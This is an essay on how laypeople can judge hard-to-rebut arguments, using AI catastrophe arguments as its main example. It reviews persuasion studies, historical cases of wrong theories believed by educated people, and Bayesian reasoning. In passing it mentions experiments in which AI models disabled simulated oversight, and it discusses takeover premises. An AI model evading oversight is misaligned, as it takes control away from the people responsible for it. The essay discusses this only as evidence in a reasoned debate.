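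The experiments with invented evidence apply less well to the AI risk debate. People who write publicly about AI risk have knowledgeable opponents with a motive to expose fabrications, so the debate is closer to the experiment in which GPT-4o had to be accurate. True claims did much better in that experiment, but it concerned past events with a large public record, and the model sometimes changed sides because the accurate facts pointed so clearly one way. Koçak and colleagues found that disagreements about existential risk from AI are mostly about causes and forecasts, so an honest advocate for either side is unlikely to run out of accurate things to say.

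Selective use of true facts is therefore the greater worry. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can describe the models that disabled simulated oversight and leave out that they were instructed to achieve a goal "at all costs". Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can describe how sensibly GPT-4o rejected the plan to give everyone tumours and leave out the experiments on oversight. Laypeople are better at checking individual statements than at other parts of the assessment, but those checks would not reveal either omission.

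Laypeople also lack the feedback they would need to learn whom to stop trusting. When Jones and colleagues told people the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently wrong adviser persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for an adviser who was always right.

Waiting is a partial remedy. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations about UK policies, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A layperson gripped by a case for or against AI risk could put off any big decision until the first impression wears off. This won't tell her whether the argument was sound, since good arguments fade too, as far as anyone knows.

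## Which wrong theories have persuaded educated non-specialists?

Educated people have believed wrong theories about the planets, ancient history, literature and medicine, often for years and after a lot of reading. Their situation is closer to that of a layperson who reads several books about AI risk than to that of participants in most of the persuasion experiments, which used short messages or a single conversation.

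### Velikovsky's planets

Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist, published *Worlds in Collision* in 1950, two years before the book on chronology that persuaded Alexander. He claimed that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, which passed close to the Earth around the fifteenth century BC, then returned fifty-two years later and temporarily stopped the Earth's rotation. He also claimed that Mars passed close to the Earth in the eighth and seventh centuries BC. He thought these events explained the catastrophes in the myths and scriptures of India, China, Greece, Israel and Mexico.

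Velikovsky's book topped the *New York Times* bestseller list for eleven weeks. The director of the Hayden Planetarium in New York promised a show based on it. A journal devoted to Velikovsky's work published 44 issues from 1975 to 1988. Readers were impressed that so many distant peoples seemed to describe the same disasters. Velikovsky also appeared to have correctly predicted that Venus would be hot and that Jupiter would give off radio noise.

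Astronomers saw that planets could not have moved as Velikovsky described without breaking the laws of conservation of energy and angular momentum. They were also less impressed by his predictions. The astronomer Carl Sagan pointed out in *Broca's Brain* (1979) that Velikovsky never gave a temperature for Venus, and that another astronomer had published an essentially correct explanation of the planet's heat ten years before him. Velikovsky also wrongly predicted that Venus would be rich in petroleum gases.

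Sagan recalled discussing the book with a distinguished professor of Semitics, who thought the ancient history was nonsense but was impressed by the astronomy. Sagan's own view was roughly the opposite. Each man recognized the errors in his own field but gave the author credit for the rest.

Studying the theory for years did not necessarily help people see that it was wrong. Leroy Ellenberger first read Velikovsky's book in 1969 and became a senior editor of a journal devoted to Velikovsky's ideas. He did not seriously doubt the theory until 1982, when the journal sent him to a scientific meeting to hand out information about Velikovsky. He later became one of the theory's critics.

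### Fomenko and Kasparov

Anatoly Fomenko is a mathematician at Moscow State University and a full member of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He and his colleague Gleb Nosovsky claim that all accepted history before AD 1000 was invented later, and that the Mongol Empire was a Russian empire whose history the Romanov dynasty erased. Halperin (2011), in *False Identity and Multiple Identities in Russian History*, cites one commentator's estimate that 30% of Russians sympathised with this "New Chronology", though it is unclear how anyone measured that.

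Fomenko and Nosovsky's method is partly statistical. They count how many words two chronicles devote to each year, and if the graphs of these counts match, they conclude that one chronicle is based on the other. If the lengths of reigns and the main events of two dynasties match, they conclude that the earlier dynasty is a copy of the later one that forgers projected into the past. To a reader who knows some mathematics, this can look more rigorous than ordinary history.

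Critics replied that the two men had adjusted the data until it matched. The men treated close dates as equal, and merged several rulers into one or split one into several, as when they turned Ivan the Terrible into four people. They dismissed radiocarbon and tree-ring dating, either of which would have refuted them. With very few exceptions, astronomers, mathematicians, linguists and historians reject the parts of the theory that fall in their own fields, though Halperin grants that the whole looks comprehensive and coherent at first glance.

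He thinks national feeling explains some of the theory's appeal to Russian readers, since according to the theory their country had once ruled the world. They also had good reason to distrust historians, some of whom had distorted the past for the Soviet state.

The best-known sympathiser was Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion from 1985 to 2000. His position was narrower than Fomenko's, at least later. Statements collected by Winter (2014) show that in 1999 he praised Fomenko's "exceptionally solid" critical analysis but allowed that people could challenge the reconstruction. In 2001 he called himself part of a team. In a later answer on his website, he wrote that he did not advocate the theory but still thought it pointed to real gaps in official history.

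Kasparov set out some of those gaps in *Mathematics of the Past*. He took England's population as 4 million in the fifteenth century and 62 million in the twentieth, which means it doubled about every 120 years. Running this rate backwards, he got only 10,000 to 15,000 people at the fall of the Roman Empire, far fewer than historians estimate for Roman times. He concluded that something was wrong with the dates.

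The arithmetic is correct, but populations don't grow at a constant rate. The Black Death alone killed roughly a third to a half of England's people. A careful reader could have found the problem without knowing any medieval history, by extending the same growth rate further back. England would then have had only one inhabitant in about 1200 BC, which is a better reason to doubt the constant rate than the calendar.

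Some of Kasparov's other questions were harder to answer on the spot. Taylor reports in *Garry Kasparov Interview from 2001* that Kasparov asked a British professor of Roman law why the emperor Justinian's code was in Latin if people in his empire spoke Greek. By Kasparov's account, the professor called it an unsolved mystery. The answer is fairly ordinary. Latin was the traditional language of Roman law, Justinian issued most of his later laws in Greek, and law teachers of the time wrote Greek versions of the Latin texts for their students. But the other people in the room would have seen a chess champion stump a specialist on the specialist's own subject.

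### Supreme Court justices on Shakespeare

In 1920 an English schoolteacher, J. Thomas Looney, argued that Edward de Vere, the seventeenth Earl of Oxford, had written Shakespeare's plays. He persuaded Sigmund Freud and, later, some justices of the US Supreme Court, whose job is to weigh evidence and argument. Newser's *shakespeare debate splits supreme court* reports that when the *Wall Street Journal* asked the justices in 2009, John Paul Stevens and Antonin Scalia favoured Oxford, while Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer favoured Shakespeare.

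Stevens had heard both sides in 1987, when he and two other justices presided over a mock trial on whether the Earl of Oxford wrote Shakespeare's works and found against Oxford. One of the three, William Brennan, ruled only that Oxford's side had not met the burden of proof, according to *The Shakespeare authorship question isn't settled*, a Los Angeles Times article by the screenwriter of a film about the theory. The trial began to move Stevens toward the opposite conclusion, according to the ABA Journal article *Justice Stevens, a Shakespeare Buff, Says Real Author Was Nobleman*. By 2009 he thought the evidence against Shakespeare was "beyond a reasonable doubt".

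Stevens explained his reasoning in a 1991 lecture, printed in Wilkes University's *The Max Rosenn Lecture Series in Law and Humanities*. The lecture is fair-minded and gives replies to most of the points on each side. Stevens observed that nearly all the plays are about the nobility, that Polonius in *Hamlet* resembles Lord Burghley, in whose house Oxford grew up, and that Shakespeare's will mentions no books. He was most puzzled that nobody in England seems to have commented publicly on Shakespeare's death for seven years, although he admitted that "historians far more learned than I" discounted this.

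Most of this evidence is an absence of records, which counts for little unless such records would probably have survived. Michael Shermer, in Scientific American's *Skeptic's Take on the Life and Argued Works of Shakespeare*, notes that no manuscripts, diaries or letters survive from Christopher Marlowe, and hardly anyone thinks Marlowe was a front for another writer. A specialist in the period knows how little paper any playwright left behind, but a judge used to modern litigants with extensive records may find the absence suspicious.

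Specialists also have direct evidence against Oxford's authorship. He died in 1604, before about ten of the plays appeared, as the literary scholar James Shapiro pointed out in an article quoted in Late Adopter's *full of sound and fury* (2010). Shakespeare wrote some of these later plays with other playwrights, and people who saw *Henry VIII* in 1613 described it as new. Oxford's supporters answer that the dates are uncertain and that he could have written the plays earlier. It is harder to explain why an early printed text of *Much Ado About Nothing* labels some of the constable's speeches "Kemp", after Will Kemp, an actor in Shakespeare's company. The writer evidently knew which of his colleagues would play the part.

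### Duesberg, Mbeki and AIDS

The most harmful of these mistakes began with a real expert, Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley who had done pioneering work on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. From 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless and that AIDS was caused chiefly by recreational drugs and the early AIDS drug AZT, or in Africa by malnutrition. He pointed to real puzzles. People fell ill years after infection, the virus seemed to infect too few blood cells to do so much damage, and in America the disease had stayed mostly within a few groups.

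Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for inventing a way to copy DNA, wrote the foreword to Duesberg's 1996 book. He described asking one AIDS researcher after another for the paper that proved HIV was the cause, and getting no satisfactory answer. The proof was spread across many studies of different kinds, so no single paper could provide it.

Some of the most persuasive evidence that HIV causes AIDS came from haemophiliacs, some of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. In 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues reported on British men and boys with severe haemophilia. About 8 in 1,000 of those without HIV died each year, the same as before the epidemic, but by the early 1990s the rate among those with HIV had risen to 81 in 1,000. Both groups had haemophilia, and recreational drugs could hardly explain the gap. From 1996, combinations of drugs designed to block HIV also cut deaths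 from AIDS sharply. A layperson could have understood both findings, but she would have had to come across them, and someone reading mainly Duesberg and his allies might not have given them much weight.

Thabo Mbeki, an economist by training, became president of South Africa in 1999. He read the AIDS dissidents' arguments for himself, partly on the internet, and in 2000 appointed an advisory panel that included both Duesberg and orthodox scientists. His government questioned the safety of antiretroviral drugs and was slow to provide them, even to pregnant women with HIV, who could pass it to their babies. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide the drugs to pregnant women more widely, and public treatment for adults began in 2004.

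In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008), Pride Chigwedere and colleagues compared how many people the government treated between 2000 and 2005 with how many it could reasonably have treated, using Botswana and Namibia as a guide. They estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths and to 35,000 babies being born with HIV. The economist Nicoli Nattrass used the Western Cape, a province that had gone ahead with treatment despite national policy, as her comparison and estimated 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007.

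Both figures depend on how fast treatment could have spread. Duesberg's arguments were also not the only cause of the delay. The drugs were expensive at first, and Mbeki distrusted the companies that sold them and resented what he saw as racist ideas about African sexuality. Still, he looked into the question himself instead of accepting what most specialists told him, which is roughly what celandine13 recommended to Alexander's readers.

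### What the failures have in common

Three of the four theories combine fields that no single reader knows well. Checking Velikovsky's theory, for example, requires knowledge of celestial mechanics and several ancient languages. Readers can easily assume that the parts they don't know are sound, as Sagan's professor did. Duesberg's theory was narrower, and his standing in the relevant field made it more persuasive.

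These writers also cite many sources. According to Halperin, Fomenko had probably put his name to more than ten thousand pages by 2011, and he and Nosovsky took from reliable historians only what suited them. At a conference in 1974, the physicist Michael Friedlander confronted Velikovsky with distorted quotations. Velikovsky had presented an astronomer as writing that the inner planets "must have originated" from the giant ones, when the astronomer had written only that "it is even possible". A footnote like that reassures readers who don't check it, and hardly anyone checks hundreds of footnotes.

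Making a theory internally coherent is easier than it looks, because an author can revise it whenever a fact contradicts it. People who credit the Earl of Oxford with Shakespeare's plays can move a play to an earlier date, and Fomenko can call an inconvenient document a forgery. The resulting theory has few contradictions, which lay readers take as a sign of truth, but specialists notice how many separate adjustments it took.

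Sound theories can have these features too. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* drew on animal breeding, geology, fossils and embryology, and readers in 1859 could have called it a sweeping synthesis with a shocking conclusion. If sound theories often have these features, finding them in an argument is only weak evidence against it.

### Two theories that turned out right

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. His evidence included the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America, matching rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, and traces of ancient ice sheets in what are now hot countries. Most geologists rejected the idea. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move continents. Wegener also cited measurements that Greenland was moving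 west by many metres a year, but the true rate is a few centimetres. Specialists accepted the idea in the 1960s, after magnetic surveys of the sea floor showed that new crust was forming at mid-ocean ridges and spreading outwards.

The other theory came from two doctors in Perth, Australia. Robin Warren, a pathologist, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, found them in almost all the ulcer patients they examined. Doctors blamed ulcers mainly on acid and stress, and many believed that bacteria could not live in the stomach. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria. His stomach became inflamed, but he did not get an ulcer. Trials then showed that ulcers usually stayed away after antibiotics had killed the bacteria. A US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics in 1994, and the two men won a Nobel Prize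 in 2005.

The table compares what an outsider could have seen about ten years after each theory became widely known.

| Theory | Proposer's field | Specialists' view about ten years on |
|---|---|---|
| Venus as a comet | Psychiatry | Almost all against |
| New Chronology | Mathematics | Almost all against |
| Oxford as Shakespeare | School teaching | Almost all against |
| HIV as harmless | Retroviruses | Almost all against |
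| Continental drift | Meteorology | Mostly against, with some prominent supporters |
| Bacteria as a cause of ulcers | Pathology and medicine | Mostly in favour |

A layperson could have reached the right view on whether bacteria cause ulcers by waiting. The claim was narrow, and doctors could test it by giving patients antibiotics and seeing whether their ulcers returned. Duesberg's claim that HIV does not cause AIDS was also testable, and it failed the tests. If a theory can be tested soon, an outsider needn't judge the arguments herself yet, though being testable soon is little evidence that the theory is true.

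Continental drift was much harder for a layperson to judge. In 1930 she would have seen Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, gathering evidence from half a dozen fields while physicists told him his mechanism was impossible. Twenty years later, Velikovsky would have looked much the same to her. The best clue to the difference was that serious geologists supported Wegener. Alexander du Toit in South Africa collected further evidence, and Arthur Holmes in Britain suggested that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents along. A layperson who knew this could reasonably have thought the question open, though it would not have justified believing Wegener. She would have lost very little by siding with his critics for thirty years, whereas siding with the critics of a true warning could do much more harm.

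### Why these cases give no base rate

These four failures and two successes don't show how often such theories are right, because people remember cases that make good stories. The failures had famous believers or terrible consequences, and the successes ended in a scientific revolution and a Nobel Prize.

Suppose outsiders had proposed 1,000 theories of this kind in the past century and 20 were true. If people now remember half of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, they remember about ten of each. Anyone who judged by the remembered cases would put the success rate at about 50%, when it was 2%. People could also underestimate the rate, because once specialists accept a theory, textbooks present it as ordinary knowledge, and later readers may never learn that anyone dismissed it. To get a real base rate, someone would have to decide which theories counted as similar and list them before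 knowing how they turned out. The remembered cases can still show that intelligence and long study don't reliably protect people from believing false theories.

### Are AI risk arguments like these?

In a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the software developer Maciej Cegłowski set out the argument for AI risk as six premises leading to disaster and disputed several of them. He then gave a reason for doubt that did not depend on the details. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in robes who make an unanswerable case that a UFO is coming. A listener might be completely persuaded and still do better to treat the robes as a reason for doubt. Cegłowski thought that the grandiosity of the AI argument, and the people it attracted, should count against it in the same way. Briggs's comparison with a man who prophesies the coming of God is similar, and focuses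 on the dramatic conclusion.

Carlsmith's version of the AI risk argument resembles these theories in several ways. It has many steps and crosses several fields, and its defenders, like Fomenko, have an answer to most objections. It has also persuaded many clever people trained in other fields. This justifies some caution, but no more than Darwin's theory, which was equally broad, would have deserved.

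The most important difference between AI risk and these theories is that established experts take AI risk seriously, as Scott Alexander pointed out in a 2015 post, *AI Researchers on AI Risk*. When he became interested in the subject around 2007, people told him to come back when someone other than internet crackpots believed it. His post listed established AI researchers who did. The case became stronger in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The median AI researcher surveyed gave such a catastrophe a 5% chance, far more than astronomers would have given Velikovsky's comet.

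This support has limits. Yann LeCun, who shared the same award, rejects the argument. Signing a one-sentence statement doesn't commit anyone to Carlsmith's premises, and knowing how to build neural networks doesn't make someone an expert on how governments would respond to a dangerous one. Duesberg shows that an eminent specialist can be badly wrong about his own subject. But he was nearly alone among virologists, whereas AI researchers are divided. In that respect the AI argument looks more like continental drift in 1930 than like any of the four failures.

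A layperson could tell that Fomenko was wrong because specialists in each field rejected the part of his theory that fell within it. She can check whether specialists also reject Carlsmith's premises in their own fields. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems would have strong enough motives to take power from everyone, and AI researchers disagree about how hard that would be to prevent. She would find disputes over most of the premises, but no premise that nearly all the relevant specialists reject.

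Researchers can also now test some of the premises by experiment, which they could not do when Cegłowski gave his talk. METR's measurements of task length bear on whether AI systems will match the best people at important work. Defenders of the argument can cite the experiments on simulated oversight to support the premise that AI systems will seek power, and Thorstad cites GPT-4o's answers against it. Both sides therefore expect evidence from real systems to matter, and a layperson can follow that evidence as it accumulates. But nobody can run a trial of the argument's last steps, in which humanity permanently loses power, and report the result, as Marshall could with antibiotics.

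## How much evidence is an argument you cannot rebut?

An argument that a layperson cannot rebut is usually weak evidence for its conclusion, because she would often fail to rebut it even if it were wrong. It is much stronger evidence if capable critics have also looked for a flaw and found none. We can use probability theory to roughly estimate the difference.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formal version of multiplying prior odds by a likelihood ratio. If C is a claim and e is a piece of evidence, then

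P(C | e) / P(not C | e) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(e | C) / P(e | not C)]

P(e | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim C is true. The left side is the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio.

Hahn defends the rule as a way to keep beliefs accurate. If we score a person's beliefs by the squared gap between her probabilities and the truth, as meteorologists do with forecasts, then someone who wants a low score should hold consistent probabilities and update them by the rule. But a person who starts with a silly prior, or badly misjudges the likelihood ratio, will still get a silly answer.

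In these terms, Alexander claims that "I find this argument about ancient history convincing" is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1. The claim covers one reader and one field, and someone could test it by giving him arguments whose conclusions are known to be true or false and recording how often each kind convinced him. If the false ones convinced him more often, the ratio would be below 1, and he should treat his conviction as evidence against the conclusion. Nobody has done this, but the experiments on lay audiences provide a rough figure for other people and subjects.

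### From a correlation to a likelihood ratio

In those experiments, the pooled correlation between an argument's quality and people's acceptance of its claim was *r* = 0.197. It takes three steps to turn this into a likelihood ratio:

1. Convert the correlation into a standardised difference, *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²), which is about 0.40. The average good argument is then 0.40 standard deviations more convincing than the average bad one.
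2. Assume that the convincingness of good and bad arguments follows two normal curves with the same spread. About 58% of the good arguments then lie above the midpoint between the two averages, and about 42% of the bad ones do.
3. Divide 58 by 42, which gives about 1.4. If good and bad arguments are equally common, one that is more convincing than average is about 1.4 times as likely to be good as bad.

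Suppose a layperson gives a claim a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, and then reads an argument for it that she finds more convincing than average. Her odds become 1.4 to 19, or about 7%. If the argument is less convincing than average, she should drop to about 4%. An extraordinarily convincing argument, two standard deviations above the midpoint, would multiply her odds by about 2.2, taking her from 5% to about 10%.

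So Alexander's ratio of 1 looks slightly too low for arguments like these, but a reader who ignored her conviction completely would usually be wrong by only a couple of percentage points.

The calculation is an illustration, and some of its assumptions are generous. The correlation comes from one-sentence arguments about subjects such as computer games, and people may do worse with long arguments about AI. It is also an average, so a particular reader could do much better or worse.

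The most doubtful assumption is that all arguments for true claims are good and all arguments for false claims are bad. Suppose instead that 70% of arguments for true claims are good, and 30% of arguments for false claims are. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.14, and the layperson who started at 5% ends up below 6%.

### When nobody finds a flaw

A careful reader who looks for mistakes in an argument and finds none has evidence for it beyond how convinced she feels. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely she was to find a mistake if there was one.

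Call that probability *s*, and suppose for now that nobody ever thinks they have refuted a sound argument. A search for flaws then always finds nothing if the argument is sound, and finds nothing with probability 1 − *s* if it is flawed. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is therefore 1 / (1 − *s*). The table uses invented values of *s* to show how finding nothing changes the probability that an argument is sound, starting from 5%.

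| Who searched and found nothing | *s* | Likelihood ratio | Chance the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice | 0.2 | 1.25 | 6% |
| A well-read amateur | 0.5 | 2 | 10% |
| Capable critics | 0.9 | 10 | 34% |

A novice who can't see anything wrong with an argument has learned very little about whether it is sound. Even 0.2 may be too high for some readers, given how rarely the Nijmegen students mentioned the flaws that researchers had put in front of them. The critics' failure to find a flaw is much stronger evidence, but the argument is still more likely flawed than sound because the initial probability that it was sound was so low.

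For a layperson, *s* also has to include the chance that critics examined the argument and that she would have heard about any flaw they found. Many bad theories have no published rebuttal because no specialist thought them worth the time. If capable critics would find a flaw 90% of the time, but she thinks there is only an even chance that any of them looked, *s* falls to 0.45, and the lack of a rebuttal raises the argument's probability from 5% to about 9%.

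People also sometimes "refute" sound arguments. Jeremy Fantl points out in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that people tend to see flaws in any argument against what they already believe. Suppose critics claim to find a flaw in a sound argument with probability *f* and in a flawed one with probability *s*. The likelihood ratio for soundness is then (1 − *f*) / (1 − *s*) if they find nothing and *f* / *s* if they object. If critics object to 90% of flawed arguments and 50% of sound ones, finding nothing multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 5, compared with 10 if they never objected to sound ones. An objection lowers a 5% chance that the argument is sound only to about 3%.

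This is closer to the situation with AI risk, where Thorstad and others say they have found gaps in the argument and its defenders disagree. If a layperson thinks able critics would have objected whether or not the argument was sound, their objections should change her view only slightly. She would learn more from an objection that the argument's defenders conceded, or from a critic who set out to refute the argument and ended up accepting it.

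### Is this an argument from ignorance?

"This argument is sound, because nobody has refuted it" is what textbooks call an argument from ignorance. It has the same form as the argument about ghosts that Hahn and Oaksford compared with one about drug safety. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) say that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. In the model above, *s* is 0 for an untested drug and rises with each trial.

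Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, add that it matters how complete the record is. In their example, the organiser of a staff picnic is asked whether Smith is coming and answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. We learn almost nothing from this if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has, Smith is coming. In between, our confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

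They tested whether people reason this way by asking 72 students to rate arguments about four kinds of record, including a library catalogue and a newspaper archive that might mention a secret treaty. Arguments with the same form as the one about ghosts got an average rating of 3.36 out of 10, so the students found them weak but not worthless. The students gave a much higher rating, 6.16, to the inference that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not say it was missing. People seem to understand that the absence of a record is stronger evidence when the source would have included it.

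By this standard, the published debate about AI risk is uneven. Some steps of the argument, such as whether an AI system would want power badly enough to take it from everyone, have attracted years of criticism. Others may have received little attention from the people best placed to criticize them. If a layperson finds no rebuttal to a claim about how governments would respond to a dangerous AI system, they should check whether political scientists have written about it.

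A similar argument appears in the philosophy of science. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013) ask whether scientists can support a theory by pointing out that nobody has found a serious alternative to it. They conclude that scientists can in principle, because repeated failure by clever scientists suggests that few alternatives exist. But the same failure could mean that the alternatives are hard to find, just as a missing rebuttal could mean that an argument's flaw is hard to find. In both cases, we need some idea of how good the searchers are.

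### Evidence that someone has selected

Both calculations so far assume that arguments and facts reach the layperson more or less at random. In practice, much of what she reads comes from people who want to persuade her and choose what to show her. Such evidence, sometimes called filtered evidence, can be worth much less than it appears.

Suppose that twenty facts bear on a claim, and that each independently has a 60% chance of favouring the claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. A reader who thinks the claim is 5% likely picks three of the facts at random and finds that all three favour it. She should multiply her odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, which raises her probability to about 15%. Now suppose instead that an advocate picks three facts that favour the claim and shows them to her. Even if the claim is false, there will be at least three such facts more than 99% of the time,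 so she learns almost nothing from the same three facts and should stay at about 5%.

A layperson who cannot rebut an argument can still learn something by asking what evidence its advocate would have shown her if he had it. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, studied this kind of inference using a reference letter for an imaginary student, James, who was applying to read mathematics at university. When his maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, readers became less inclined to admit him. The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who met James once a term, and a slightly positive effect when the teacher had already praised his mathematics.

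Punctuality isn't a fault, so the readers must have been responding to what the letter left out. A teacher who wanted to help James and knew his work would have mentioned any talent for mathematics, whereas the tutor might not have known about it. Similarly, an AI company might argue that a model is safe by describing how politely it refuses bad requests, without mentioning tests for deception. A reader could reasonably become more worried after reading this, but only if she has some reason to think that the company ran such tests and would have published good results.

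Selection also affects the ratio of 1.4. Experimenters wrote the arguments behind that figure and made no effort to repair the bad ones. If only the more convincing arguments spread, nearly every argument that reaches a layperson will sound convincing, whether it is good or bad. The ratio then moves back towards 1, and Alexander's claim becomes more accurate.

### From a sound argument to a true conclusion

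An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, "All cities are in France, so Paris is in France" is a bad argument for a true conclusion. A layperson who finds a fatal flaw in an argument for AI risk should go back to the probability she would have given that risk without the argument, which may not be zero.

A sound argument may also establish only a probability. Carlsmith's argument supports a probability of catastrophe, which he eventually put at more than 10%. Suppose a layperson takes 10% as its conclusion, would otherwise have said 1%, and thinks there is a 34% chance that the argument is sound. Her overall estimate should be 0.34 × 10% + 0.66 × 1%, or about 4%. She could easily mistake her 34% confidence in the argument for 34% confidence that a catastrophe will happen.

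An argument can also be hard to rebut and still probably fail because it has many premises. If it has ten, and each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%. A reader who checks them one by one will find none to reject, since each is very likely true. That isn't a reason to accept the conclusion, and she can doubt it without knowing which premise is false.

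However, the conclusion may have other support. If there are several independent routes to an AI catastrophe, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, so three routes with a 5% chance each give about 14%. Real routes are unlikely to be independent, because most of them require very capable AI systems and a failure to control them. The total for the three could be from 5%, if they always happen together, to 15%, if no two ever do.

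Critics tend to multiply the probabilities of an argument's premises, while defenders tend to add more routes to the same outcome. Both methods are legitimate, but using only one gives a misleading answer. If there are three independent routes, each with a 5% probability, refuting one lowers the total risk from about 14% to about 10%. That is a meaningful reduction, but most of the risk remains.

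### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

So far the layperson has been unsure whether the conclusion is true. Some people are sure that it is false, and philosophers have asked whether they may ignore arguments for it altogether. Saul Kripke raised a puzzle about this in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, which he published only in 2011, according to the philosopher Rodrigo Borges. It goes roughly as follows:

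1. Someone knows that a claim is true.
2. Any evidence against a true claim is misleading, so she knows that any evidence against this one is misleading.
3. She should disregard evidence that she knows is misleading.
4. She should therefore disregard all evidence against the claim, whatever it turns out to be.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would let anyone who knows something refuse ever to reconsider it. *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* contrasts this with Hume's advice that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence.

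The standard reply comes from Gilbert Harman, who discussed the puzzle in print in 1973. Suppose I know that Tom stole a book. I can infer today that any evidence of his innocence would be misleading. But if I then receive such evidence, I may no longer know that Tom did it, and so I may no longer know that the evidence is misleading. Someone who is 99% sure of a claim still has to take new evidence into account. If that evidence is ten times more probable when the claim is false than when it is true, her confidence should fall to about 91%.

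Harman's reply works against someone who says she knows AI could never kill everyone, so any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. It does not work against Alexander, who ignores a new theory of the Bronze Age because he can't tell good theories from bad ones. That reason would be just as strong if he had started out 50% confident in the theory.

### Fantl's defence of the amateur

Fantl thinks Harman's reply is correct about surprising evidence, but that knowledge often survives an argument one can't answer. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" if a person has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and cannot say what is wrong. Most people are in this position with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, or with a trick proof that 1 = 0 with a hidden division by zero. They still know that things move and that 1 is not 0.

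Fantl extends this to some controversial claims. Clever people who disagree with us about vaccines or the Kennedy assassination have had plenty of time to construct arguments, and many of these use methods we don't understand. We should therefore expect that there is an argument we can't answer, so we learn little when we come across it. Fantl quotes the philosopher Tom Kelly, who gives two competing explanations for our failure to find a flaw, either that there isn't one or that we aren't good enough to see it.

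This is the missing-rebuttal model with a low value of *s*. Suppose an amateur and an expert both start out 99% sure that an argument is misleading, and neither can find a flaw. If the amateur had only a 20% chance of finding a flaw that was there, she should still be almost 99% sure. If the expert had a 90% chance, his confidence should fall to about 91%. If knowledge requires 95% confidence (an illustrative figure), the amateur still knows that the argument is misleading, but the expert no longer does. Fantl accepts this odd result and says that a lack of expertise can sometimes protect knowledge.

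One could object that the amateur should distrust her own reasons just as much. Fantl answers that people are better at judging some kinds of evidence than others. He admits that he would probably be fooled by a statistical case for psychic powers, because he knows little about such statistics. So he can discount that case and keep a belief based on evidence he judges well.

This answer helps much less with AI risk. A layperson who is confident that AI will not cause a catastrophe usually has no familiar evidence on the question. She may feel that the idea is absurd, or reason that people have always managed to control machines, but it is disputed whether future AI systems will be like earlier machines. If she discounts every argument she can't assess, she should discount the reassuring ones too. That leaves her with her prior. If her prior is a 5% chance of catastrophe, she can't claim to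 know that there won't be one.

Fantl also considers dismissing arguments because people have fallen for similar ones before, which is close to what Briggs did with prophecies. He mentions that people may be too easily tempted by arguments that a new technology is dangerous. But he is wary of this method because it lets people dismiss too much. Scientists have often believed convincing arguments that turned out to be wrong, so by the same reasoning we could ignore whatever scientists say now.

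The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has objected that an amateur should ask what an expert would do. If an expert who couldn't find the flaw would have to lower his confidence, it seems strange that the amateur can keep hers because she never looked for it. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, replies that the amateur may presume that an expert would find the flaw. He grants that if she learns that an expert looked and failed, she may lose her knowledge. This is a large concession for AI risk, because some established AI researchers have examined the argument and come away worried.

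Fantl also acknowledges that his principle covers what people should do when they know an argument is misleading, but not how they can tell whether they know this. He compares it to the rule that you can serve a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy. The rule is true, but following it could kill someone if the cook is wrong about what is in the dish.

### Evidence one has not seen

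Ballantyne is better known for a problem about evidence that a person knows exists but has not examined. In an example that Fantl quotes from a 2015 paper, you thought carefully about an economic question fifteen years ago and reached a view, then became busy with work and family. Now you search for the topic online and find hundreds of articles and books you haven't read, some of which clearly challenge your position. Your old reasoning still seems right to you, but Ballantyne thinks that in many cases like this, keeping the belief is no longer rational.

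Nearly every layperson is in this position on AI risk, including those who have read a lot about it. A reader who worked through Carlsmith's argument in 2021 and has read nothing on it since has missed years of replies, and experiments on AI systems that did not exist when he wrote.

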